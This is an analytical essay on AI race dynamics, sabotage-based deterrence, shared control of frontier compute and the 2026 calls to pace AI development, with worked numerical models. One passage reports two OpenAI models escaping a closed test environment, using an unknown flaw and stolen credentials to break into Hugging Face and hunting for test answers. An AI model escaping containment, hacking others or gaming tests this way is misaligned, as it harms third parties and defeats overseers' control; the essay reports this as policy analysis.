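Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the cost of the disaster if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of acting. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, success must be worth about 12 to justify a strike that is 90% likely to succeed, and 910 to justify one that is 10% likely to succeed. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore deter strikes, and the value needed to justify a strike also rises with *D*.

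The paper's model of an AI race includes no such retaliation, and a country that waits doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, because its rival may build the dangerous system anyway. *D* then drops out of the calculation, so a country has no reason to hold back, however much it fears a catastrophe. This result assumes that neither side can affect what the other does. An agreement would change that, and so might a threat to sabotage the other side's project.

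*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, so whoever controlled or destroyed its factories could hold back everyone else's AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any great power would try to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded. If every power expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

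It could work as follows:

1. Each state spies on its rivals' AI projects and says what would provoke it. The main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.
2. If a rival seems to be crossing the line, the state quietly sabotages its training runs.
3. If the rival continues, the state moves up an escalation ladder to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres and their power plants.
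4. As a last resort, it threatens things the rival values that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend leaving data centres open to attack and building them far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. This limits AI differently from a compute cap, because countries could keep improving their models as long as none tried to leap ahead of the rest. The simplest version needs no treaty, though the co-authors hope that states would later add inspections and perhaps jointly controlled off-switches.

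In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare AI deterrence to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also think it protects against loss of control, since people would oversee AI least during an intelligence recursion. Even the allies of a country attempting one would have grounds to object.

### Whether the threat would work

Spies first have to recognise a dangerous project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, warns that they will look mainly at chips, compute and data centres and may miss a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its low cost surprised senior American officials. Spies may also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one, for example if China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service. Watching a rival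 closely enough to be sure may mean learning its secrets, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft.

Superintelligence projects are presumably rare, so false alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that warning signs appear 90% of the time if it is and 10% if it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, an intelligence agency would get 18 true alarms and 98 false ones. An alarm would be right about 16% of the time, so country B from the earlier example would still wait. A second, independent alarm would raise the figure to 62%, and B would attack with a 38% chance of being wrong.

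Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their strategy. That is true and a good argument for inspections. But a state that has publicly promised to attack at a certain point is under more pressure to act on a doubtful alarm than one that has made no such promise.

The red line is also blurry, because companies are likely to hand over research to AI gradually, with no obvious day on which it becomes fully autonomous. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only a year or two from building the next generation of AI by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threat.

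Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is also a problem. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists it, along with unclear red lines and uncertain retaliation, among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say the strategy doesn't depend on attribution, because a country will hesitate to start a project that is likely to be sabotaged, no matter by whom. But they also want early sabotage to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. Sabotage can't serve as a warning if the rival mistakes it for a software bug, so the attacker has to admit responsibility, at least privately, and the rival then knows whom to retaliate against.

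A country might not be deterred even by near-certain sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100, the project costs 5, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. Trying is still worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, while giving up is worth 0. To deter the state, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the project, which would make a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state that expected a strong response would pursue dominance regardless. Even if one did, they argue, the threat of sabotage would slow it down and force it to spend money on defences, and defying the threat would reveal its intentions to everyone else.

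States may also have too little time to escalate. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that a state can't know in advance whether the milder attacks will work, so it may have to try them before stronger ones. There would be time for this if an intelligence recursion took months or years to produce superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but not if it took days or weeks, as one of their critics fears.

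Deterrence depends on data centres staying vulnerable, which may be its biggest weakness. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because it slows both sides, but expects it to delay progress rather than stop it permanently. If companies learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only way left to attack them. Companies have a strong incentive to learn this, since the same defences keep thieves from stealing their models' weights.

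Other researchers want to make countries harder to hurt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry and propose strengthening the AI industry so that an attack on it would achieve less. That would reduce the temptation to strike first, but it would also protect a country that really was trying to dominate the others.

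### Putting frontier compute under shared control

Rivals would have less reason to spy on or bomb each other's AI projects if they ran a joint project instead. Proposals for joint AI projects often borrow from existing institutions, whose voting rules differ. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote, publishes its results and does no military work. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave votes in proportion to investment. The American company Comsat began with 61% of the votes, and a later agreement capped any member's share at 40%.

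CERN's rules would protect small countries, but publishing everything would make dangerous methods available to everyone. Intelsat's rules are more likely to attract the United States, which could keep most of the control by providing most of the money, but they would do little for a country that feared American domination.

Some plans would allow only one body in the world to develop advanced AI, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium that Miotti and two colleagues proposed in 2023. Belfield suggests a less exclusive project, led by the United States and its allies.

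The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, published in 2026, combines MAIM with a joint AI project. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute into one or a few sites, starting with existing data centres. Only this organisation could supervise AI research above a compute threshold, which would fall as algorithms improved. It would be structured like the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951. A strong executive could act quickly, member states could constrain it on important decisions, and a parliament could dismiss it.

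| Plan | Who may build frontier AI | Who can stop a project | Who gets the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Any state, short of a bid for dominance | Any state able to sabotage it | Each state keeps its own |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Nobody above the cap, apart from exemptions | American or Chinese inspectors; any member by force, as a last resort | Everyone keeps existing models, and members can use the coalition's chips |
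| Multi-Sovereign strategy | The international organisation | The organisation, a large minority of members, or a strong state by force | Members, through quotas that reflect population and need |

If a member broke the rules, the organisation would cut off its access, first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to ordinary computing power. Harsher penalties would need more votes. Members could also act without the organisation. A group of them (about 30%, as an illustrative figure) could switch off any computing site. In an extreme case, a single country could bomb a site, even one belonging to the organisation.

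Such a low threshold makes it hard for a majority to protect a dangerous project. If each of 20 members has a 40% chance of recognising that a project is dangerous, and they judge independently, at least six will object 87% of the time, but a majority of 11 will object only 13% of the time. The low threshold will also stop some safe projects. If each member has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe project, six or more will do so about 1% of the time.

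In practice, governments don't vote independently, so six allies of one great power could switch off a site to win a trade dispute. The strategy allows for a higher threshold, possibly above 50%, which would prevent this but make it easier to shield an ally. The default also matters. Under MIRI's consensus rule, one powerful member can block an inspection, whereas the Multi-Sovereign rule lets one bloc hold up development. For a government that mainly fears domination, an unnecessary delay is probably better than a blocked inspection.

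The organisation itself would use advanced AI only for tasks such as making AI safe and defending against its dangers. Members could run the organisation's models for approved purposes, and would gradually get back control of more chips once the situation was stable. They would also share the technologies that the AI invented.

Carrying out this strategy could be dangerous. Its author expects the United States and China to resist and wants France, Britain and other European countries to press them into joining. The European countries would announce in advance what they considered intolerable and respond to it first with market restrictions, then with cyberattacks and sabotage, and finally, possibly, with missiles. The author describes this as a warning rather than a threat, but Washington or Beijing might not see the difference. The author is also unsure whether the approach would do more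 good than harm, and recommends that willing countries start a smaller project in the meantime.

### When a safety limit protects the leader

A limit that reduces the risk of catastrophe can make domination more likely, most simply by freezing the leader's advantage. Critics made this complaint about the 2026 calls for a slowdown. Suppose country A has 500,000 advanced chips, country B has 100,000, and both accept the same cap on training runs. They can train equally capable models, but A can run five times as many copies and use them to develop weapons or hack. If the agreement also restricts new chips, B can't catch up.

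Equal limits on total chips would be fairer to B. But either A would have to give up 400,000 chips or B would have to get 400,000 more, and the second option would leave more hardware available for a race if the agreement collapsed. Quotas based on population would be even harder for the leading country to accept. The United States has about a quarter as many people as China, so a purely per-person quota would give it about a quarter as much compute. The Multi-Sovereign strategy argues that the most populous countries won't accept less per person forever. That may be right, but an American president seems unlikely to agree to such a quota while the United States is ahead.

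A limit can also exempt governments. If companies have to stop at a cap while armies carry on, the best models will belong to the armies, which already have the most weapons. This would help a leader planning a coup. Several of the earlier drafts therefore cover military AI as well. Foreign inspectors would then have to enter military data centres, where they might learn what the army was working on. They could instead measure only how much compute a site used, but this would become an increasingly poor measure of danger once existing models could do AI research themselves.

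Finally, the inspecting organisation could itself become dangerous. If it held most of the world's frontier compute and could cut off any country's AI, anyone who wanted to rule the world would have reason to try to take control of it. Under the Multi-Sovereign strategy, the organisation would monitor every interaction between its AI systems and the outside world to catch misuse. If that included ordinary people's questions to a chatbot, it would have a record of what people everywhere were thinking.

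### What it costs to disperse control

Giving several parties each the power to halt an AI project is probably the best protection against a captured inspectorate, since a would-be dictator would have to win over or defeat all of them. To use that power well, each party has to understand what the project is doing, but this gives more people the chance to copy its weights or methods, which makes misuse more likely. Governments could limit leaks by giving most members an off-switch and only summaries of the research, though members who saw only summaries might use it too often or too late.

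Having several off-switches also slows the work. A project developing defences against a fast-spreading pathogen may not be able to wait for six governments to withdraw their objections. One solution is to make stopping easy but let the executive restart certain emergency work for a few days before needing the members' approval. However, a dishonest executive could declare one emergency after another.

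Sharing the benefits gives weaker countries a reason to remain members and makes a lead in AI less frightening to countries without one. A new vaccine is easy to share, but sharing a model that can design vaccines is riskier because someone might use it to design pathogens. The organisation could let members use such a model without giving them its weights. Members would then depend on the organisation to keep the service running, much as countries depend on chip suppliers under Belfield's agreement.

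To anyone mainly concerned about domination, including military AI in the agreement and having several off-switches seem worth the drawbacks. Equal limits are harder to judge because they would reassure the weaker side, but the country with the most to lose could reject the whole agreement, leaving the race without any limits.

### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Defenders of a treaty reply that racing would concentrate power even faster. The Multi-Sovereign strategy describes how this could happen. Countries that let AI make decisions quickly would outcompete those that waited for a parliament to debate them. Companies would merge to pool their chips, and governments might take over the largest ones. As AI replaced workers, taxpayers and soldiers, governments would have less need of their citizens. In some oil-rich states, rulers already have less reason to listen to their citizens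 because they can live off oil revenue.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a related argument that a race makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely, so rational states should prefer mutual restraint. But these states have difficulty trusting each other, as in Carlsmith's example of a race between two countries.

In the January essay, Amodei doubted that governments could be made to hold back at all. He argued that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI is so valuable and nobody has a convincing way to enforce a halt. He proposed instead to deny China advanced chips for a few years. Democracies could then use some of their lead to develop AI more carefully, under common laws that kept their own companies from racing each other. He also called for firm rules against using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home.

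The plan would protect democracies from China if everything went well, but it would give one side an advantage that might provoke the other to attack. Its domestic rules would also depend on the governments they were supposed to restrain. The Multi-Sovereign strategy warns that a coalition with a large lead would be tempted to keep it rather than let others in.

The case against an AI race is strongest when the concern is domination by a company or a coup, since pressure to win gives firms and governments an excuse to avoid oversight. When the concern is domination by another state, the case depends on the terms of the treaty. A cap that the United States and China could both verify, with no exemption for their militaries, would probably disperse power more than a race between them. If the cap stopped only companies, however, it might be worse than the race, because each government would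 face fewer rivals at home.

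## Buying time: the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

In January 2026 Amodei doubted that anyone could get rival governments to hold back on AI. By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help make that possible. They worried more about speed than about any particular level of capability, because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building the next ones. They wanted safety research and government to have time to catch up, and did not name a capability limit.

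### AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help, and the successor then does the same. If each generation is better at research than the last, each may also arrive sooner. Suppose the first successor takes 12 months to build and every later one takes half as long as the last. The next three take 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, and however many generations follow, the total stays under two years. A three-month safety review would fit easily into the schedule for the first model, but it would take twice as long as building the fourth. Shortages of chips and electricity would eventually stop the intervals from shrinking, though perhaps not before they had become very short.

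Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, says the company is moving towards this point but has not reached it. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude let them produce about four times as much, which the company thinks was somewhat high.

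Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. One of Anthropic's standard tests is to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Claude is less reliable at deciding what to try next. Anthropic had its models suggest alternatives for 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But for 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

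That weakness matters because the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does its share of research ten times as fast as people would.

- If its share is 80%, research goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times as fast.
- If its share is 95%, research goes about 6.9 times as fast.
- If its share is 100%, research goes ten times as fast, and no longer has to wait for people.

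So someone can accept all of Anthropic's figures and still doubt that full self-improvement is close. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports such doubts. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, sees an over 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### From an option to a demand

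In June, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. It promised to work on ways for companies to check that their rivals had stopped, and said it would expect to slow down if others near the frontier verifiably did so. It thought it would accomplish much less if it stopped on its own, because another company would take the lead. Fortune (2026) noted that the appeal came as Anthropic, worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

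In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased research model. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skill. The models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's systems and look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own work. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model. It also paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

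On 28 July, employees of the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). It did not ask any company to slow down yet. A copy of the list at launch (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI employees made up about three-quarters of the signatories. The list is good evidence of worry inside those two companies, but much weaker evidence about Google and Meta, which are far larger.

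OpenAI's position was similar to Anthropic's. Both companies endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

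On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the slowdown itself. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face breach had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. A more capable swarm, equally misaligned, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The essay proposes three steps:

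1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. They check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised evaluators at OpenAI too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

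On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law and announced further steps by Anthropic.

| Text | What it asks for | What its backers promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June | The option of a coordinated slowdown or pause | Research on verification, and probably to slow down if rivals verifiably do |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | US support for building the tools to slow down | Nothing |
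| Amodei, 12 September | A slowdown in three steps | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| Amodei, 30 November | A law that includes a speed limit on self-improvement | A 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones, and a delay to Anthropic's next model |

### What to do with the time

Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense because nobody had a good use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little about misalignment by studying them. Today's models do misbehave, and researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

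A moderate slowdown could provide that much time. Anthropic reports that the length of the software tasks models can complete now doubles about every four months, while it used to double every seven. If progress returned to the old rate, models would still come to handle tasks 16 times as long, but it would take 28 months instead of 16, a gain of one year.

Progress in alignment research would mean being able to predict what a model will do when it believes nobody is testing it. Outsiders could check for progress by, for example, training hidden goals into some models and seeing whether a laboratory's tools find them. A slowdown would probably help because researchers would have longer to study each model before a more capable one replaced it, but companies would still have to give them enough staff and chips.

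A slowdown could also delay some safety research, because AI now does part of it. In April, Anthropic had Claude agents study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it. Even so, a safety team that had to wait longer for better agents would lose some help with its research.

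Outside oversight depends less on time, because a company could give evaluators access tomorrow without slowing down, and could also slow down for a year without letting them in. Progress would mean having evaluators who can see how a company trains its models, publish their findings without its permission, and report to somebody who can order it to stop. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. The proposed evaluators have no such backing.

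The mismatch in speed is easiest to see in law. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Union's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. In that time, a quantity that doubles every four months grows about 860-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 48-fold. Slowing down would therefore leave a new law much less out of date. Success would mean a law in force and a regulator with the staff to apply it, and a slowdown cannot guarantee either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complains that OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If companies keep lobbying like that, legislators could get nothing done in the extra year.

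The last use is economic adjustment, which for many people is the main reason to slow down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes acquaintances who know little about AI safety but support a slowdown because of jobs, and cites a poll from October in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Even if nobody uses the time well and the same people may eventually lose their jobs, a slower pace means fewer of them are looking for work at once. Suppose AI displaces 2% of workers a year and each needs a year to find another job. Then 2% of the workforce is out of work because of AI at any moment. If displacement goes twice as fast, the figure is 4%, and higher still if the extra competition makes jobs harder to find.

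Progress would mean that statistics reveal job losses within months and that displaced workers soon earn nearly as much as before. In his June essay, Amodei suggests better tracking of the labour market, tax credits for firms that keep staff, long-term income support and wage insurance, according to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Wage insurance pays part of the lost income when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If it covered half, a person whose pay fell from $60,000 a year to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year.

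A limit on frontier development, like a training cap, still leaves employers free to adopt existing models. Anthropic expects companies of 100 people to increasingly do the work of 1,000 even if AI stops improving. A tax on AI use, which felipecalerof proposed, would do more to protect jobs.

### A limit on the rate of progress

A limit on speed avoids some of the problems of a cap. Governments do not have to agree on which capability is too dangerous or on when research can resume, because research never stops. They do have to define speed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers the idea to a pause but complains that nobody knows how it would work.

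Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period as a partial answer. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will begin with 14, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

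The wait sets a minimum time between generations. Even if training took no time at all, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year and a 60-day wait only six, so the runaway in the earlier example could not happen. A 14-day wait would allow 26. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer hopelessly small. Even if the dangerous stretch lasts six generations, six such waits add up to only 12 weeks. Anthropic calls the offer an experiment and a first small step. It seems useful as a test of whether a company can follow such a rule, but it would gain almost no time.

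The wait has the advantage of applying only to capabilities research. Safety researchers can use the new model from the first day, which gives them a head start. The loophole is that a company can describe the same experiment as either safety or capabilities research. Someone would have to monitor what the model was working on, which is why Amodei wants the evaluators in place before the speed limit.

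In its June post, Anthropic also puts verification first and acknowledges that it will be hard. Developers can hide a training run much more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and a company that secretly continues while the rest pause may take the lead. The companies would also have to agree on what triggers a slowdown, what ends it and who decides. In early September, legislators in the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the laboratories to negotiate this kind of pacing framework among themselves immediately, with independent verification, because government was moving too slowly. But Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally challenging, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product.

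MIRI's draft would start with a deal between the United States and China. Amodei would start with companies in democracies and approach China later, so for some time only the democracies would be slowing down. His plan therefore relies on the United States being far enough ahead of China to give up some of its lead.

### Whether chip controls help or hinder a deal with China

Anthropic wants the United States to protect that lead by refusing to sell China the most advanced chips. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and concludes that it has enough of a lead to slow down. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, nine times the compute is worth two years of algorithmic progress. Two years probably overstates the lead, since the best Chinese open-weight models trail by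 months despite the shortage of chips. Parrack lists the failure of export controls as one way the argument could be wrong.

Controls that make a slowdown feasible for the United States can make an agreement unattractive to China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling as leverage for mutual limits. To illustrate with invented values, suppose China values racing with full access to chips at 0.8 and racing under controls at 0.5. A mutual slowdown is worth 0.4 to China if the controls stay and 0.7 if they end.

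- Without controls, China prefers racing (0.8) to any slowdown on offer.
- With controls that the United States will never lift, China still prefers racing (0.5) to a slowdown (0.4).
- With controls that end when China signs, China prefers the slowdown (0.7) to racing (0.5).

On these numbers, export controls lead to an agreement only if the United States is willing to give them up. Amodei's second essay combines safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls", which is the middle case. This approach might still produce smaller agreements, such as the incident hotline that followed Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. An agreement that really limited Chinese development would probably have to offer China chips, perhaps delivered only to data centres that both sides can monitor.

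The controls could also make China more suspicious. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Chinese leaders may doubt that a country that says it needs a lead to be careful will be careful once it has one.

### Too self-serving or too timid

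The investor David Sacks objects that companies are free to slow down without waiting for the government. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. That is true of a long pause, but companies have sometimes acted alone anyway. OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, then released it in early September. The programmer Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, argued in June that a leading laboratory that wants a slowdown should bar itself from using its best model for AI research, but Anthropic was doing the opposite. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small concession to Howard's argument, and suggests that Sacks has a point and that companies could do more by themselves than they have.

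Others suspect that Anthropic wants a slowdown because it is ahead. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya reads Amodei's essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that the concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its share sale. Karpf does not want the industry to regulate itself.

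The suspicion is more justified for some rules than for others. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly slow the leading developer and let others catch up. Costly tests or a ban on open weights would hurt smaller rivals more. A government that wanted to avoid entrenching Anthropic could adopt the waiting period and pay for the tests itself.

Some critics make nearly the opposite complaint. Häggström points out that Anthropic is taking part in the dangerous race that Amodei wants to slow. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to Berkowitz, Anthropic has also gone back and forth on whether slowing down unilaterally is worthwhile. These criticisms are a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's promises, but they are a weaker objection to the proposed law, because nobody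 has to trust the company if outsiders check its compliance and a government enforces the rule.

### The cost of delay

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster technological progress can make a catastrophe less likely over the long run. Some dangers last only while a society stays at a certain level of technology. If that level carries a 1% risk each year, the total risk is about 10% for a society that spends 10 years there and about 18% for one that spends 20. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety.

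The argument is weaker if the danger comes from the speed itself, as Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge. Suppose ten new models each carry a 1% risk if their developers rush and a 0.3% risk if they test properly. The total risk is then about 10% with rushing and about 3% with proper testing. Loss of control through self-improvement looks more like this kind of danger. A pandemic that somebody could engineer with existing models looks less like it, because a slowdown could leave the world exposed for longer before better vaccines arrive. A government worried mainly about pandemics therefore has less reason to support pacing than one worried about loss of control.

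Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the interests of people alive today. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will eventually die of something. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths but carried a 10% risk of killing everyone, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it brought the risk below about 9.3%. The first year or two of serious safety work could easily reduce the risk that much. Later years might not, though anyone who also counts future generations should be willing to wait much longer.

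Under many assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to develop AI quickly until it is nearly ready, then pause briefly before using it fully. If the slowdown comes earlier, more people die and researchers learn less, because the models they can study are less like the dangerous ones. Amodei's reason for slowing down in 2026 but not in 2023 is much the same. If self-improvement is as close as Clark thinks, Bostrom's pause and Amodei's slowdown would come at about the same time. If self-improvement is ten years away, a slowdown now would use up political goodwill that governments will need later.

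## How long a pause can hold, and how long governments can still impose one

A pause gains time only while the parties keep to it, and governments can start one only while they can enforce it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026) calculates how long two rival countries would have good reason to maintain a pause. Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to impose one.

### Why a leader that stops stays ahead

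Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wants to test agreements such as Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Gan's model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The leader's capability, *F*, runs from 0, where AI can do all the engineering in machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's speed is

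d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here *K* is the leader's compute and *x* is the share it spends on making AI more capable. Research productivity, φ, rises tenfold between 0 and 1, because better AI helps with AI research. Because of the square root, four times the compute only doubles the speed. Compute doubles every six months, so the speed it allows doubles every year. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

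The follower, with capability *B*, has two sources of progress:

d*B*/d*t* = *a* × eᵞᵗ × φ(*B*)/φ(0) + δ × (*F* − *B*)

The first part is the follower's own research, which starts at a speed set by *a* and grows with compute at the rate γ. The second is diffusion, which is what the follower picks up from the leader, for example by copying its algorithms. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month (10.6% in Gan's baseline) and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

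Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so a leader that stops keeps its lead for longer than six months. A simpler version, in which neither compute nor productivity grows, shows why. Suppose the leader stops when it is 100 points ahead. The follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts at 16.7 points a month, which would erase the lead in six months if it continued. But with 50 points left, the follower gains only about 10 a month, and with 10 left, fewer than 5, because it has less and less to copy. For a gap *G*, the time to catch up is

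*T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ

which comes to 12 months here.

Gan chose the baseline to match the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. The project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

The leader could therefore pause alone for a year. If it did safety research in the meantime, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29% in Gan's baseline. A year's pause by both countries would lower it only slightly more, to 27%. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. The risk falls to 7% with a two-year pause and 2.3% with a three-year one.

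### Why the time to respond shrinks

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips and use them to serve customers or study safety. The gap in capability stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the more compute a follower would have if it decided to cheat. After a year, its own research would start at twice the speed. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. This time falls by less than half each year because diffusion doesn't depend on compute.

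The leader has only that long to discover the cheating and respond. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

### What keeps both countries in the pause

Gan then asks whether each of two countries would join a pause and comply with it. In this illustrative example, each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at a further 4. They share control equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one does and 40% if neither does. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

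- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
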